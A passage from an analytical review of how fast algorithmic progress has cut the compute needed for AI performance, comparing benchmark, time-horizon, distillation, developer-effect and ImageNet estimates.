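A lower k raises the estimate because it both attributes more of the past improvement to b and makes each unit of b equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

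The fixed amount of training text can't explain the low slope, because it should have made the slope higher. Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3.1 on the same corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) point out in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. That is far more text than suits a model with 8 billion parameters. Going from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion raises compute 51-fold, but according to the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, it lowers the loss by as much as a 260-fold increase would if the developer had divided compute well between parameters and data at both sizes. Correcting for this would lower k further and make progress look even faster.

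The team also estimated k from all models with known compute, ignoring their release dates. That gave a k of 0.22 and progress of only 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold a year. They expected this k to be too high, since later models had both more compute and better methods. An ordinary least squares regression that included release date gave progress of 20-fold a year, with an interval from 7 to 40. This implies a k of about 0.12, as low as in the LLaMA 3.1 family. But compute and date rose together, so their effects are hard to separate in this regression, as in the one for text loss.

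### The least compute that reaches a score

A more direct method, which doesn't require a slope, is to pick a level of performance, find the first model that reached it, and track how much less compute later models needed to reach it. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this in an appendix, using capability bands 0.3 units wide. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of 10.

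Comparing models released close together can produce absurd rates of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about 244-million-fold in a year.

*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) relies mainly on benchmark scores. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher takes the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fits a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

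Scher then averages the slopes, with subjective weights that favour thresholds with more data. The weighted mean is a 57-fold reduction a year, rounded to 60 in the title, and the median is 16-fold. The mean is higher largely because of the threshold at a score of 45, where the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, based on six models released within seven months. Without that threshold, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold.

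A commenter objected that the result depended too heavily on two models with unusually high compute, Grok 3 and the largest LLaMA 3.1. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a mean of 44-fold and a median still at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Models missing from the dataset are a harder problem. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, but weaker models trained with less compute had probably passed some of them earlier, so starting those lines at GPT-4 makes them too steep. Noise in the compute figures also matters more here than in a regression on all models, because the method selects the models with the lowest figures.

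Scher also compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Seven and a half months later, a small Qwen3 model scored higher with 7.8 × 10²³, an 11-fold saving, or about 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Some of the computation saved in training is therefore needed again when people use the model.

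These estimates all measure catching up, or how quickly others can reproduce an ability that already exists. Scher distinguishes this from progress at the frontier, which is how far improved algorithms raise the best performance possible with a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier to measure because the original model and the one that matches it both exist. Measuring progress at the frontier requires a comparison with a model that nobody trained, such as a far larger version of an old one. The rate of catching up matters for how soon smaller groups can build dangerous systems, while the rate of frontier progress matters for how quickly the best systems improve.

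### From task length to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a different outcome. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human, and the tasks are mostly in software. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that time horizon depends on effective compute through a power law. The rate of algorithmic progress is then

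g_A = g_Y / γ − g_C

where g_Y is the growth rate of the time horizon, g_C that of training compute, and γ the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. They estimate γ at about 0.454, using the LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and correcting for the fixed amount of text.

If a horizon doubles every seven months, its natural log grows by 1.19 a year, so the log of effective compute has to grow by 1.19/0.454, or 2.6, a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, it accounts for 1.4 of that. The remaining 1.2 corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 a year. The paper's estimate from the full data is 3.5, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 37.

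The result is sensitive to the period. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites METR's updated figures, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023. Using the faster trend with the same γ and growth in compute gives about 18-fold a year, which is close to Scher's median for roughly the same years. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies may therefore come from the dates they cover.

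As with the capability index, the fixed recipe keeps changes in training data from biasing the slope, but not g_A. If developers collected better examples of software work between one generation of models and the next, g_A includes the resulting gain.

### Text chosen for the test

Developers know which skills the popular benchmarks test and can choose or write training text to match. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from pages selected for educational value. The essay gives rough guesses, chosen to multiply to 600, of a factor of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 6 from cheaper hardware. These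 guesses illustrate how training data suited to the test could matter more than the algorithm.

Measured progress differs between benchmarks, as it should if developers focus their data work on certain skills. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes for a forecast, compares successive Qwen models. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 3-fold to 10-fold a year on two tests of general and scientific knowledge, but more than 10-fold a year on mathematics and coding.

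In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) find a sharper contrast in about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. They estimate the best score that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, then check whether a curve fitted to older models still describes newer ones. The curve still held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the best attainable score in mathematics kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with a single rate of 6-fold a year for every skill, although scores near a benchmark's ceiling leave little room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues also found the largest gain from specially chosen text in mathematics. This doesn't prove that data caused the difference, since new ways of training models to reason may also help most in mathematics.

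Test questions can also leak into the training data, for example when someone posts them online with answers and a developer later collects the page. Suppose a model would answer half the questions on a test correctly, and leaked answers raise its score to 55%. On a benchmark with α = 1, this raises the capability estimated from that score by 0.20 units, which is equivalent to 3.3 times the compute if k is 0.168. The model's other scores would dilute the effect, but some models have only four.

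For the text-loss regression, Ho and colleagues could look up which models had trained on the test text. Large developers disclose much less about their recent models' training data, so the same check isn't possible for the benchmark studies. Instead, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' capabilities on recent benchmarks for which a leading developer had published its own scores with their capabilities on recent benchmarks for which none had. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

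The gap of 0.12 units is mildly reassuring because it is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and it would inflate the estimated rate only if it grew over time. At this k, though, it also equals the gain from doubling compute. The test would miss leaks that affect both groups and training that improves a skill both groups measure.

### The teacher's compute

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and published compute figures usually count only the student. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This is about a 33-fold saving if only the student is counted. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and training both took about 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

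When a teacher model wrote some of the training data, the accounting must also include the compute used to write it. Suppose the first model to reach some score has 400 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ operations to train. A year later, a student with 10 billion parameters reaches the same score after training on 2 trillion tokens, half a trillion of which the larger model wrote. Training the student takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²³, operations. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher used 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹, or 4 × 10²³, operations to write its share, more than three times as many as it took to train the student.

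| Compute counted | Operations | Apparent reduction in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10²³ | 83-fold |
| Also writing the teacher's text | 5.2 × 10²³ | 19-fold |
| Also one twentieth of the teacher's training | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 10-fold |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | none |

The third row would be fair if 20 students shared the teacher. The published estimates generally use the first row's count. That may be right for a group that can get the teacher's text cheaply, since someone else has already paid to train the teacher, but it's wrong for predicting how much the best models will improve. This is why the rough notes on software progress exclude distillation.

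Leaving out the teacher model's compute inflates the estimated yearly rate of algorithmic progress only if distillation contributes more over time. If distillation improved every student by the same factor, whatever year it was trained, the factor would cancel out. But teachers have grown, and a student of the same size tends to score higher when trained on a better teacher's text. The estimate then counts growth in the teachers' physical compute as progress in the students' algorithms.

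Published compute figures can cover different parts of training, even within one comparison. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, counts that model's pre-training, distillation and fine-tuning, but not its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For one rival model it counts only a single later stage of training, and for another only the trillion tokens of a middle stage. The report discloses these differences. It calculates compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the size of the model being trained, so its figure for distillation leaves out the teacher model's compute.

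Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models they believed to be distilled, because compute used on other models would distort the link between compute and capability. Including them lowered the estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. One likely reason for the small change is that their main method tracks the most capable models, and distilled models are mostly smaller versions of those. Scher keeps distilled models because developers will naturally use existing models to train new ones. The choice probably matters more for Scher's estimate, because a method that selects the model trained with the least compute at each score will tend to pick distilled ones.

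Researchers also cannot reliably tell which models to exclude as distilled. Ho, Denain and colleagues could use the Qwen 2.5 family only in the version of their analysis that allowed distillation, whereas Whitfill, Snodin and Becker chose the same family because they thought it involved little distillation. Some leading models may also be partly distilled. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

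An estimate that excludes every known distilled model still includes the benefits of filtered web pages, answers written by paid experts, text aimed at particular benchmarks and any undisclosed synthetic text. Ho considers better data a major source of progress, but isn't fully convinced that distillation and synthetic text explain the estimates of very fast progress, since studies that try to exclude them also find fast progress.

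### The rates side by side

The table gives the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed performance fell each year. The first row is the text-loss regression.

| Estimate | Outcome | Models released | Yearly reduction | Range | What is fixed about data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on fixed text | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Number of tokens; known distilled models excluded |
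| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Capability index | Up to 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Corpus within each family, for the slope only; known distilled models excluded |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, least squares | Capability index | Up to 2025 | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | No measure of the text |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Capability index | Up to 2025 | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 | No measure of the text |
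| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (mean) | 2 to 200 | Nothing; distilled models kept |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 2019–2025 | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 | Corpus within two families, for the slope only |

The ranges are of different kinds. The one for direct observation runs from the lowest result to the highest, while Scher's is an 80% range around a personal best guess of 20-fold, which also draws on earlier studies. Ho's later essay gives the lower end of the range for the main capability-index estimate as 2 instead of 1.

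The five benchmark estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. All use compute figures from Epoch AI, and two use slopes derived partly from LLaMA 3.1, the model family that Ho, Denain and colleagues found suspicious. Most also rely on the assumption that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the slope of the capability index in their model, list this assumption as a weakness and call for estimates at several scales.

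Later work in 2026 has reused these figures without narrowing the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates into a central rate of 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, and finds that its sources differ by a factor of ten.

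That pooled rate is lower partly because it mainly concerns the cost of running models. Its primary source is *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After restricting the sample to models anyone can download and run, and allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute about 3-fold a year to algorithms. Distillation could account for much of this too, since a small model that has learned from a large one is cheaper to run. For training, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

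## Developer effects as a partial stand-in for private datasets

Companies rarely disclose their training text, but we almost always know which company developed a model. If one company has better text than its rivals for years, its models should keep scoring higher than their compute and release dates predict. A regression with a fixed effect for each developer would capture this advantage. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran such a regression in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025.

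### From log-odds to compute

The outcome is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Questions have up to ten options, so a model that guesses gets about 10%. The score y is corrected for this, which turns a raw score of 40% into about 33%. Mertens and colleagues then take the log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. Their equation is

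ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β_c × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here C is training compute, δ is a constant for the period of release, ν is a constant for the developer and ε is the residual. The three periods each last nine to twelve months. Ten large developers have their own constants, and the others share a baseline.

The estimated β_c is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. Dividing any other coefficient by β_c converts it into powers of ten of compute:

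compute factor = 10^(coefficient / β_c)

The coefficient for the last period is 0.692, which gives a compute factor of 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. A model from the last period therefore did as well as one from the first period with 7.5 times the compute. Microsoft's coefficient of 1.407 gives a compute factor of about 60 relative to the small developers.

For example, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists Microsoft's phi-4 as having 14 billion parameters and 9.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 8.2 × 10²³ training operations. For a model with that much compute in the last period, the equation predicts a corrected score of 18% from a small developer and 47% from Microsoft. The small developer would need about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach 47%.

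The 7.5-fold gain equates to roughly 3.5-fold a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods, close to the 3-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated from text loss. But the coefficient for the middle period is 0.702, so all the shared progress came between the first and second periods. Among the 122 models from the large developers, the total gain is only 2.2-fold and not statistically significant.

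### The frontier and the small models

Compute, period and developer together explain 53% of the variation in log-odds. Among the large developers' models, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the residuals is equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute. Some of that gap must come from errors in the compute figures, but its size suggests that an individual model's efficiency is hard to predict from its developer.

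Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier to compute. They find a much larger role for other factors among small models, where the compute needed to reach modest scores fell by up to 8,000-fold. They break down two comparisons, in units of log-odds:

| | LLaMA 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | 5,000-fold increase | 50-fold decrease |
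| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes the same amount in both columns. It looks minor at the frontier because compute grew so much there. The 80–90% figure therefore doesn't mean that better data or methods did less for large models.

The small-model comparison overstates what Nvidia achieved with little compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller model with distillation on 94 billion tokens. The compute figure of 10^21.4 operations matches the retraining alone. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 300 times as much compute.

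### What Microsoft's factor of 60 could contain

Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, teacher models, fine-tuning and engineering together as possible sources of a developer's advantage. Microsoft is a good test case because it built its Phi family of small models around unusual training text.

The Phi models probably account for much of Microsoft's estimated effect. Most of the sample comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The leaderboard included Phi-3 mini, small and medium, and Phi-3.5-MoE, but a model entered the regression only if its dataset size was known or estimated. Microsoft qualified for its own constant because the data included more than three of its models.

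Microsoft put unusual effort into its training text. For phi-1.5, an early member of the family, the developers chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" material on them. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the only non-synthetic training data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code. Phi-1.5 used exactly the same architecture as the previous model, phi-1. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes phi-4's architecture as barely changed from phi-3.

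This text could produce a large Microsoft effect if it were much better than other developers' text, but other factors could produce one too. Abdin and colleagues write that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, so some of the advantage may come from GPT-4's training compute, which isn't counted in the Phi models' totals. They credit phi-4's performance to better data, a better training curriculum and new post-training methods, but don't say in that summary how much each contributed. Microsoft's factor of 60 combines the effects of text and methods, as do the yearly coefficients in the text-loss regression.

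The choice of test may matter too. Textbook-style explanations of science and general knowledge are good preparation for an academic exam, so Microsoft's advantage could be larger on MMLU-Pro than on, say, writing or translation. Zhang and colleagues point out that post-training can also raise scores without changing pre-training compute. In some cases it has done so by including test material. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's original tests partly because some developers' fine-tuning data included two of them. Hugging Face looked for uncontaminated replacements and chose MMLU-Pro as one of them.

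Outsiders can't settle the question by training another architecture on Microsoft's text. The European Open Source AI Index's *Phi* entry records that Microsoft released no datasets for phi-4 and described them only in very general terms.

### Data improvements that other terms absorb

A developer's constant can capture only an advantage in data that lasts throughout the sample. Other improvements in data affect other parts of the equation:

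| Change in training data | Term that mainly absorbs it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains on more tokens | Compute |
| A developer uses its best text only in its largest models | Compute |
| All developers adopt cleaner web text | Period |
| One developer has better text throughout | Developer |
| One developer's text improves faster than its rivals' | Residual |

If every developer adopted the same better data filter in late 2023, the gain would be part of the 7.5-fold shared progress and not the developer effects, even if it were the most important improvement of the period. The developer effects are therefore not an upper limit on the contribution of data. They aren't a lower limit either, because a developer's advantage may have nothing to do with data.

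Microsoft's data also changed over time. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 5 trillion tokens, larger and better than the one for Phi-3.5-Mini. The team used a stronger quality classifier, new mathematics and code data, synthetic text from phi-4 and a larger share of reasoning material. Suppose Microsoft's text was worth a 30-fold increase in compute at first and a 120-fold increase later. With equally many models from each stage, Microsoft's constant would correspond to a factor of 60. The difference in text alone would then make the earlier models seem half as efficient as expected and the later ones twice as efficient.

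*Sloth* (2024) proposes a scaling law with an efficiency term for each model family instead of each developer. This would separate Phi-3 from Phi-4 and move some of the change in data out of the residual. The new term would still combine the effect of data with the effects of everything else that changed between the two generations.

A constant estimated on models from 2022 to 2025 may not apply to a company's later models either. Microsoft AI (2026) reports training a newer model, MAI-Thinking-1, from scratch, without distillation from other companies' models. If Phi's advantage came largely from GPT-4, MAI-Thinking-1 would not share it.

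Developer constants address part of Whitfill's objection about selection, because they absorb any lasting advantage a developer has in methods. But they don't help when a developer gives its larger models better text than its smaller ones.

### How firm the estimates are

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with quarters and with a smooth time trend instead of the three periods, and with two other curves instead of the standard log-odds. They also added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the developers with their own constants, and used a mathematics benchmark for 785 models. The main results changed little, which makes it less likely that the developer effects are an artefact of release timing or of one test. None of these checks varies the training text, so they don't help to separate data from methods.

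The compute factors are less certain than the coefficients used to calculate them, because the slope, β_c, is in the exponent. The 95% interval for β_c runs from about 0.41 to 1.17. Over that interval, with Microsoft's coefficient held at 1.407, its compute factor would range from about 16 to 2,500. The 7.5-fold shared gain would range from about 4 to nearly 50.

The slope also differs between small and large models. Among the large developers, it is 1.10 for models below the median compute and 0.47 for models above it. The estimated shared gain is then 1.7-fold in the lower half, which is not statistically significant, and about 50-fold in the upper half. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope between periods, but this doesn't show whether the slope changes with scale.

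Some developer effects depend on very few models. In the full sample, Microsoft and Nvidia have the same estimated efficiency. Among the large developers' models with above-median compute, the coefficients imply that Microsoft is about 200,000 times as efficient as Nvidia. No real difference in text or methods could plausibly be that large, and one or two poorly scoring Nvidia models may explain the estimate.

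Microsoft's small standard error of 0.086 is weak evidence that its effect is estimated precisely. The calculation groups residuals by developer, and each developer's constant forces that developer's residuals to sum to zero. The standard error therefore mostly reflects uncertainty in the other coefficients, such as the slope for compute, and hardly reflects how much Microsoft's own models vary.

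The 809 models are also far from independent. Mertens and colleagues found the dataset sizes of 211 base models and assigned them to 770 leaderboard entries, many of which are fine-tuned or merged versions of the same few models. For example, Hugging Face lists eight entries named Calcium-Opus-14B, all from one user, with corrected MMLU-Pro scores between 46% and 48%. Two of them are the same model stored in different number formats.

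These derivatives can distort the baseline as well as exaggerate the sample size. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the large developers. The other 687 form the comparison group, and many of them are other people's versions of the large developers' models. For example, the leaderboard includes a hobbyist's fine-tune of phi-4, which benefits from Microsoft's training text just as phi-4 does. If the regression counts such a model as a small developer's, Microsoft's text raises the baseline that Microsoft is compared with, and the estimate of Microsoft's advantage is too small.

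For closed models, the compute itself is uncertain. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 49 models from LifeArchitect.AI, a website that publishes estimates for models whose developers disclose little. They put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 operations, but OpenAI has not published the model's size. If the true figure were a tenth of that and the slope stayed the same, compute's contribution to the improvement from LLaMA 2 70B to GPT-4.5 would fall from 2.9 to 2.1.

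Compute estimates can be wrong even when a model's parameter and token counts are published. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The paper lists it at 10^25.8, which is what the usual formula gives if all 671 billion parameters are counted. This makes DeepSeek V3 look about 18 times less efficient than it was, and may help explain why DeepSeek has the smallest advantage of the ten large developers, at 2.3-fold. The same mistake would hide part of Microsoft's advantage in Phi-3.5-MoE, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

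## ImageNet and other tests with a fixed training set

Microsoft keeps Phi's training text private, but researchers in image recognition have shared a training set since before 2012. ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, supplies 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and tests whether a model can sort new photographs into 1,000 categories. If every model learns from the same photographs, better training data can't explain why later models do better.

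The regressions on language models can estimate only the product of data quality, q, and data efficiency, u. With a fixed training set, q stays the same from year to year, so any change in the product must come from u. A test like this measures how much methods improved on one set of photographs, but not how much researchers would have gained by collecting better ones.

### The same accuracy for a 44th of the compute

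Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later neural networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. To match it, a network had to include the right category among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images (79.1% top-5 accuracy).

They retrained most of the networks themselves from open-source code, with few changes to the recommended settings. For each network they multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in a pass and the number of passes it took to reach the target. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which they give as a halving every 16 months. Part of the saving came from needing fewer passes over the photographs and part from cheaper passes:

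| Network | Fewer passes | Less compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

AlexNet made 90 passes over the ImageNet photographs and EfficientNet-b0 needed only 4. On a logarithmic scale, fewer passes account for about 82% of EfficientNet-b0's reduction in training compute and 47% of ShuffleNet v2's. Better data can't explain these gains in data efficiency, because the photographs were the same.

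The exact figures are sensitive to small choices in training. At first, many of the networks Hernandez and Brown trained reached the target at exactly the 31st pass through the data, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) dropped tenfold. They then made the rate fall more smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. This problem may not affect the 44-fold figure, because the training compute for EfficientNet was reported by that network's developers.

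The estimated saving depends on how long AlexNet trained. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training set, and counting only 62 passes would reduce the saving to 30-fold. Other choices probably make the estimate too low. The developers of the later networks tuned them for the best final accuracy rather than for reaching AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and the copy of AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained seems to have started from better initial parameters than the original.

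### A regression with two ceilings

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) ran a regression on published results instead of retraining models. Their sample has 124 models, with at most three from any paper. They left out reimplementations, whose reported accuracy they found unreliable, and models produced by automated architecture search.

The outcome, P, is the share of test photographs for which the model's first guess is right. Apart from random error, the fitted equation is

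P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × t + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × t + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is the logistic function, C and D are effective compute and effective data on a logarithmic scale, and t is the number of years since 2012. Compute is in multiples of AlexNet's, and the number of images is in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million. For AlexNet, t and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783), or 0.71 × 0.86, which is 61%. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 63%.

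Because the two factors multiply, each one limits accuracy. With the methods of 2012 and the standard photographs, accuracy would reach at most 86%, even with unlimited compute. With unlimited photographs but AlexNet's compute, it would reach at most 71%.

Progress in methods raises both ceilings, but it raises the compute ceiling much faster than the data ceiling. For a model from 2016 with the same compute and photographs as AlexNet, four years of progress on the compute side alone raise the prediction from 61% to 70%, while the same period of progress on the data side alone raises it by less than one percentage point. The yearly data coefficient of 0.019 isn't statistically significant, since its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089.

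A year of progress on the compute side has the same effect as increasing the natural logarithm of compute by 0.159/0.154. The halving time is therefore ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu report nine months, the average over many resamples of their data, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better methods mostly helped researchers get more out of their compute, not their data. This is compatible with EfficientNet-b0 needing 22 times fewer passes over the data, because they count stored photographs as data and include every pass in compute. A network that needs 4 passes instead of 90 therefore saves compute in their equation, whereas Hernandez and Brown call the same saving data efficiency.

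The small data coefficient is also less informative than it looks, because Erdil and Besiroglu found that their sample was too small to estimate the data coefficients reliably without penalizing large coefficients. They penalized the yearly compute coefficient equally, and it was still eight times as large, so the penalty can't explain the whole contrast. But modest progress in learning from a limited number of photographs could easily go undetected in this sample.

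### Easy and hard targets

Hernandez and Brown's rate applies to one level of accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu object that an easy target makes progress look slow, because early networks can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes progress look very fast, because early networks might never reach it at all. They estimated how long it takes for the compute requirement to halve at five targets:

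| Accuracy of first guess | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

Epoch AI, in its summary of the study, warns on this basis that estimates from a single target can vary about tenfold.

The tenfold range comes almost entirely from the last row, and it also depends on the yearly data coefficient, which may be zero. Putting the published coefficients into the equation for a 2017 model trained on the standard photographs reproduces the first four halving times to within a tenth of a month. The halving time is shorter at higher targets because the data ceiling rises slowly each year, and a small rise saves a lot of compute for a model just below the ceiling. If the data coefficient were zero, the halving time would be about eight months at every target that models could reach with the standard photographs. They could not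 reach 88% accuracy, and even with the published coefficient they could not reach it until 2023.

Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes only by a factor of 1.4. Direct measurements also vary little with the target. Hernandez and Brown repeated their comparison with ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, as the target. Compute requirements halved every 17 months, compared with 16 for AlexNet, and the closeness of the two figures surprised them. The warning still applies to targets near the best result achieved so far, where a single new model can change the estimate a great deal.

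Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown, and the simplest explanation is that the regression is imprecise, since its interval easily includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap to the easy target, but in their own table, their equation gives 7.7 months, less than half of 16, even for a target below AlexNet's accuracy. They also suggest that their estimate captures faster software libraries, which the retrained networks all shared. But a faster library mostly reduces the time an operation takes, not the number of operations, so it would affect their figures only for models whose compute they inferred from training time by assuming that chips ran at about 30% of their top speed.

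### Pairs that shared their photographs and pairs that didn't

Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to divide the improvement between well-known models:

| Models compared | Algorithms | More compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
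| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were all trained on the standard ImageNet training set, so new data does not explain why ResNet-50 performs better than AlexNet. The exact share of 64.9% is less certain, because it comes from the fitted equation rather than an experiment on the two networks.

The other pairs lack this control. Google trained BiT-L and ViT-H/14 first on JFT-300M, a private collection of about 300 million images, and then on ImageNet. The equation adjusts for the larger number of images but counts each private image as equal to one from ImageNet. If the private images were more varied, or had worse labels, the effect would appear in another part of the equation.

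If each image in a collection were worth two ImageNet photographs, D would rise by 0.063 × ln 2, or about 0.044, which equals 2.3 years of the estimated progress on the data side. A few models trained on unusually good or bad outside images could therefore change the yearly data coefficient substantially.

Epoch AI sums up the shares as roughly 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. The 10% covers only the estimated benefit of having more images, because the equation doesn't measure the benefit of better ones.

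### How new information gets into a fixed dataset

A benchmark can fix the list of training photographs without completely fixing what a model learns from. Hernandez and Brown's benchmark rules forbid human captions and training images from outside ImageNet, but allow automated augmentation. Flipping a photograph of a dog, for example, adds the programmer's knowledge that a dog facing left is the same kind of thing as a dog facing right, which the model would otherwise need more photographs to learn. Under these rules, any resulting gain counts as algorithmic.

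Training labels can be improved without changing the photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that vision transformers by Jiang and colleagues reached about 87% accuracy without extra training images. These models were trained with "token labeling", in which another trained network supplies a separate label for each patch of a photograph. These labels give the model much more information about each photograph than ImageNet's single label does. The method resembles distillation, and a count of the model's own training compute would leave out the compute used by the labelling network.

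Outside data can also enter through pretraining, as with BiT-L, even if the last stage of training uses only ImageNet. A comparison excludes outside data only if every network started from random parameters and was trained without using an outside model.

Researchers spent a decade trying ideas on ImageNet and keeping those that raised the score. Some of those ideas presumably work better on ImageNet's photographs and categories than on images in general. Although the training set stayed fixed, researchers' growing experience with it shaped their methods. Measured progress on ImageNet may therefore be faster than progress on an image task that nobody had practised on.

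Andrej Karpathy's retraining of a network from 1989 shows how much such experience can help. Yann LeCun and colleagues had built the network to read handwritten digits. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Karpathy added modern techniques one after another, including dropout, a newer optimiser and a different activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input). These changes cut the test error by more than half without additional data or compute.

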